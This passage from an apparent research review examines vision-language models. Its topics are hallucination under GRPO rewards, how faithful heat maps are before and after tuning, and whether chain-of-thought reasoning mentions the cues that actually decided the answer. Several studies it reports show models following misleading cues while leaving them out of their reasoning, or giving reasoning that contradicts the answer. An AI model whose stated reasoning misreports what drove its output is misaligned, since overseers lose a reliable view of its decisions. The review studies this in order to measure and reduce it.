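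The usual reward, which checks only the final result, does little to prevent a model from misdescribing the image. Suppose GRPO samples four responses and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final result. Two responses are correct, but one of them misdescribes the image. Both receive an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the misdescription as strongly as the accurate description. If an accurate description earned an extra 0.5, and one of the two wrong responses also described the image accurately, the rewards would be 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The advantages would then be about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training would favor the more accurate of two responses with the same final result.

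The experiments described earlier fit this account. Wu and colleagues' models solved more puzzles when the reward also covered the transcription of the image. Song and colleagues found that GRPO with a reward for drawing boxes around objects produced better visual representations than supervised tuning.

Rewarding the final result can still help if the task is hard to complete without reading the image correctly. That may be why Zhang, Liao and colleagues' model answered questions about still images more accurately after training on visual games. Reinforcement learning seems most likely to increase hallucination when a model can earn the reward by guessing or by using knowledge from text, and when nothing checks the description that leads to the answer.

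## Do explanations of a tuned model match the evidence it used?

A hallucination benchmark counts a model's label of "waterbird" as correct even if the model based it on the lake behind the bird. The lake isn't valid evidence for the label, so the same model may well fail on a duck standing in a field.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's evidence is invalid. If the model based its label on the lake, a heat map that highlights the lake is faithful, even though the lake is a bad reason for the label.

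### Right answers without valid evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how fine-tuning changes the evidence behind image classifications. They studied two versions of CLIP and two other models that match images with text, ALBEF and BLIP. For each image, they made a heat map for the correct class by multiplying the model's attention by its gradient, keeping the positive values and averaging over heads. If $H$ is the heat map and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share of heat on the object is

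$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\sum H\odot M}{\sum H}.$$

Evidence counts as valid if this share is at least 0.5. Each image then gets two letters, the first for a right (R) or wrong (W) prediction and the second for valid (R) or invalid (W) evidence. The two measures are

$$\text{Prediction Trustworthiness}=\frac{RR}{RR+RW},\qquad \text{Inference Reliability}=\frac{RR}{RR+WR}.$$

Prediction Trustworthiness is the share of correct predictions that have valid evidence. Inference Reliability is the share of images with valid evidence that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 bird photographs correctly, and evidence counts as valid when the heatmap falls mainly on the bird. If that happens for 60 of the 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 incorrect ones, trustworthiness is 60/80, or 75%, and reliability is 60/70, or 86%.

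Wang and colleagues compared each untuned model with three tuned versions. The first, linear probing, trains a new classifier on top of a frozen encoder. The second continues training with CLIP's original image-text objective, and the third is ordinary fine-tuning on class labels. The table gives averages over the four models and four datasets: ImageNet, Caltech-101 (everyday objects), Stanford Dogs and CUB-200-2011 (bird species).

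| Version | Accuracy | Prediction Trustworthiness | Inference Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| Linear probing | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP's original objective | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

Trustworthiness fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons with an untuned model. Six of the eight exceptions were on the bird dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the low initial accuracy of ALBEF and BLIP on birds, but three of the six bird exceptions came from CLIP, whose initial accuracy was above 50%.

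Reliability rose a great deal, but only about as much as accuracy did. On average, it was 2.9 points above accuracy before tuning and 1.9 points above it after ordinary fine-tuning, so the rise adds little evidence that tuned models make better use of the object.

Some of the fall in trustworthiness could also come from the gain in accuracy. With the larger CLIP model on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.2% and lowered trustworthiness from 87.1% to 83.0%. The published scores imply that only about 76% of the images the untuned model got wrong had valid heat maps. If tuning had corrected a random sample of those images and left every heat map unchanged, trustworthiness would still have fallen to 84.7%, more than half of the observed drop. The share of all images with both a right answer and valid evidence rose from 55% to 67%. Right answers based on the background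 also became more common, and they made up a somewhat larger proportion of all right answers than before tuning.

### How much depends on the heat map

Linear probing lowered average trustworthiness the most, even though it doesn't change the encoder's weights and therefore doesn't change its attention. Only the gradient part of the heat map can differ. The new classifier may rely more on background information, or the gradients of its scores may produce a different map even if the classifier doesn't. The two measures can't distinguish these possibilities.

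Wang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on the smaller CLIP model with a second kind of heat map, which uses the gradient but not the attention. Ordinary fine-tuning again lowered trustworthiness, but by 9.0 points instead of 3.1. Changing the heat map lowered the untuned model's score by 14.6 points, more than any of the three tuning methods did with either map. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning lowers trustworthiness is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much, although both maps use the same gradients and could share a fault.

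The masks also affect the trustworthiness scores. ImageNet and Stanford Dogs use a rectangle around the object, which includes some background, and most of their scores are above 80%. The bird dataset uses exact outlines, and its scores range from 13% to 64%.

If a heat map is unfaithful, both measures describe where the map falls, not what evidence the model used. A model that relied on the lake would still get a full score whenever its map happened to cover the bird. Tuning could also change how faithful the map is, so measured trustworthiness could rise or fall even if the model kept using the same evidence. Wang and colleagues treat faithfulness as outside the scope of their study and rely on earlier work that rated their main method the most faithful for transformers.

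Which pretraining appears to produce the best explanations can depend on the explanation method. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, trained the same network from three pretrained starting points to detect polyps. All three versions were more than 99.5% accurate. On 50 images annotated by medical experts, the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the expert's box 36%, 68% and 96% of the time for the three versions. With GradCAM, another common method, the figures were 38%, 76% and 56%, so the second version scored best instead of the third.

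### The same heat maps before and after tuning

The most direct way to test whether tuning makes a VLM easier to explain is to apply one explanation method to the same model before and after tuning, then check both explanations by altering the image. Very few studies do this. The clearest example is *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, on chest X-rays. It compared the original model with two LoRA versions that earlier work had tuned to give the same answer when a question is reworded. One version changes only layers 15 to 19, and the other changes all 34.

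They first checked whether attention fell on the areas that radiologists had marked. They then covered each of the image's 256 patches in turn with a plain fill and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer dropped. These drops form a second map, which shows where hiding part of the image affects the answer. The table gives the results for the versions tuned on 500 examples.

| Measure | Original | Layers 15–19 tuned | All layers tuned |
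|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attention inside the radiologist's outline (CheXlocalize images) | 7.2% | 21.0% | 42.9% |
| Share of attention inside the radiologist's box (PadChest images) | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Share of the covering effect inside the box (PadChest images) | 14.8% | 14.7% | 18.0% |
| Correlation between attention and covering effect (PadChest images) | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

Tuning made the heat maps look much more convincing on the first dataset, but on the second it made them no better at predicting which patches mattered. When all layers were tuned, the answers depended slightly more on the marked area, but the attention maps barely reflected this. That version also gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time, so much of what determined its answers may have come from outside the image.

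The correlations are close to zero, and their sign varies. On a third dataset, VinDr-CXR, they were between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three versions. Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that is spread out, since hiding one of ten patches that show fluid may change nothing. But on PadChest, integrated gradients, which don't rely on attention weights, also correlated negatively with the size of the covering effect, both before and after tuning.

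Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the location test works because two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed it. The contrast with the VLM is weaker than they suggest, because the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, less often than for the fully tuned MedGemma. The covering experiment is a better reason to distrust the VLM's heat maps.

Other medical studies compare explanations before and after tuning without altering the evidence. *MedBLIP* (2025) shows attention maps for one chest X-ray. Fine-tuning concentrated attention on the lungs, yet some tuned versions still described findings that weren't there. In *Fine-tuning Vision Language Models with Graph-based Knowledge for Explainable Medical Image Analysis* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on retinal images produced correct diagnoses but inadequate explanations. Only a version trained on explanations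 derived from a graph of medical knowledge could say where the damage was. Experts and a teacher model scored those explanations for accuracy and clinical relevance. The scores are useful to a doctor but don't show that the model based its diagnosis on the damage it described.

No comparable before-and-after test of heat maps appears to exist for preference optimisation. The gradient maps that Song and colleagues made for DPO concern the training loss, so they are not such a test.

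### Does written reasoning mention what decided the answer?

Many VLMs now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. A common test of this reasoning adds a misleading cue to the input. If the cue changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is an incomplete explanation of the answer.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. The text cues included a hint naming an answer and asterisks around one option. The visual cues included a hint written on the image and a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed a model's answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

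Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the cues they used far more often than the other models did. Instruction-tuned models and models given supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning almost never mentioned them. Even the reinforcement-learning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box.

This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The groups contain different base models, and the reinforcement-learning group includes large commercial systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The supervised group also includes VLM-R1, which was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

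The gap between the groups mostly disappears on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The table shows four of the 12 models.

| Model | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, mismatched background | Reasoning that cites the background as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V-11B (instruction-tuned) | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA-CoT (supervised on written reasoning) | 95% | 36% | 94% |
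| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (instruction-tuned) | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| QVQ-72B (reinforcement learning) | 96% | 62% | 88% |

LLaVA-CoT is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2V-11B, so the first two rows are close to a before-and-after comparison. After supervised tuning on written reasoning, the model cited the background more than twice as often, and its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds fell by 13 points. It disclosed its use of a poor cue more often, but it also seems to have relied on that cue more.

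How often models cite a cue they used also depends on the cue. When the same 12 models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, they gave the person's gender as a reason at most 1% of the time, although many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite cues that seem reasonable to use, such as a lake when identifying a waterbird.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, confirm that a model can mention a misleading cue and still follow it. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes of coloured polygons that it had described correctly without cues. When marks on the image indicated a wrong answer, the model chose that answer in 88% of scenes, and in 80% of scenes it did so without mentioning the marks. When a misleading text hint accompanied the marks, the model chose the wrong answer in 98% of scenes, but the share with no mention of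 either cue fell to 12%. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the reasoning mentioned only the text hint. A single score that combined mentions of both cues would have hidden how often the reasoning left out the marks.

Asking the model to first describe the visual evidence and any cues didn't help it resist misleading cues. In 40 matched scenes, errors where it didn't mention the cue fell from six to zero, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned a cue in all 48 of its scenes and still followed the misleading cues in half of them.

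### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The evidence is better controlled on a narrower question, whether the reasoning leads to the answer. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) first tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 45,000 examples of written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on spatial questions. Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the reasoning indicated a lamp, but the model answered "box".

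Most of GRPO's accuracy gain only recovered what the supervised stage had lost, since the original model scored 64.2% when it answered directly. The rise in contradictions is unsurprising because the reward covered only the final answer and the format.

Kancheti and colleagues then added targets for consistency and for accurate descriptions of the image. They calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each target and add it, with a weight, to the usual one:

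$$\hat A=\hat A_{\text{task}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\hat A_k,\qquad \lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_k+\eta(\tau_k-\bar c_k),$$

where $\hat A_k$ is the advantage for target $k$, $\tau_k$ is the required score and $\bar c_k$ is the current average. The weight $\lambda_k$, which they keep between 0 and 5, rises while the model misses the target and falls once it meets it. With $\eta=0.05$, a required score of 0.95 and an average of 0.75, the weight goes up by 0.01.

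This lowered contradictions to 1.7% and raised accuracy to 67.2%. A judge model accepted 86.0% of visual statements as accurate, up from 72.7%. Simply adding rewards for consistency and well-placed boxes to the usual reward gave 4.2% contradictions and 65.0% accuracy. Most of the improvement in consistency therefore comes from rewarding it in any form.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, also found that consistency generally fell as GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Mixing misleading captions and reasoning into the training data made the model more robust to such captions but did not stop the decline. Rewarding consistency helped, but combined with the misleading data, it taught the model to follow any text that looked helpful. Results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between datasets, so the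 exact size of these effects is uncertain. Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were considerably more consistent than the open ones, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause the decline.

Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A model could base its answer on the lake and then write several sentences about webbed feet that lead to the same answer. To find out whether the reasoning matters, researchers have to change or remove it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning of five open models with a short, uninformative sentence. One of them, ViGoRL-Spatial, became 1.0 to 5.2 points more accurate on all five benchmarks, so it evidently didn't need the reasoning it normally wrote.

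They also started the models' reasoning with a false claim. The models that still answered correctly tended to be those whose reasoning contradicted their answers. These models were robust partly because their answers didn't depend on the reasoning they had written. A high consistency score can therefore be a bad sign when the reasoning starts from a mistake.

### Changing the visual steps

Some newer models zoom in on parts of the image as they reason, and the enlarged crops look like direct evidence for the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two such models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They either replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the image or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy on V* Bench, which asks about small details in large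 images. The last row shows results for a model the researchers trained.

| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 points | −13.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |
| Trained with a reward for useful crops | −3.7 points | −17.8 points |

The crops in the first two models had almost no effect on the answer, so a user who treats the crop as the reason for the answer would usually be mistaken. The models may still have relied on the original image, which remained available throughout.

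Liu and colleagues blame rewards that encourage a model to zoom in without checking whether the crop is useful. Their own reward is higher when another model can answer the question from the crops alone, and when the crops are smaller. GPT-4o answered correctly 75.9% of the time from the crops of a model trained with this reward, compared with 41.0% from Pixel-Reasoner's crops. The effect of wrong crops on accuracy grew much less than this, and on a second benchmark, HR-Bench, the effect was not statistically significant on average. The training made the crops better evidence, but the results only modestly support the claim that it made the model use them.

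Judging each reasoning step against the image has a similar limit, because an accurate description can still have no influence on the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps that describe the image separately from those that draw conclusions, which catches right answers reached through false descriptions. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) has models compare nearly identical images and separates failures to see a difference from reasoning that doesn't match what the model perceived.

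Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Be Faithful When Response*, tried to build that influence into the training data. They removed one step at a time from correct reasoning and kept only examples in which at least one removal made the answer wrong. Supervised tuning on 20,000 of these examples raised a small Qwen3-VL model's average accuracy from 70.9% to 79.0%, and reinforcement learning then added half a percentage point. They did not repeat the removal test on the tuned model, so it is unclear whether its answers depend on its reasoning more than they did before.
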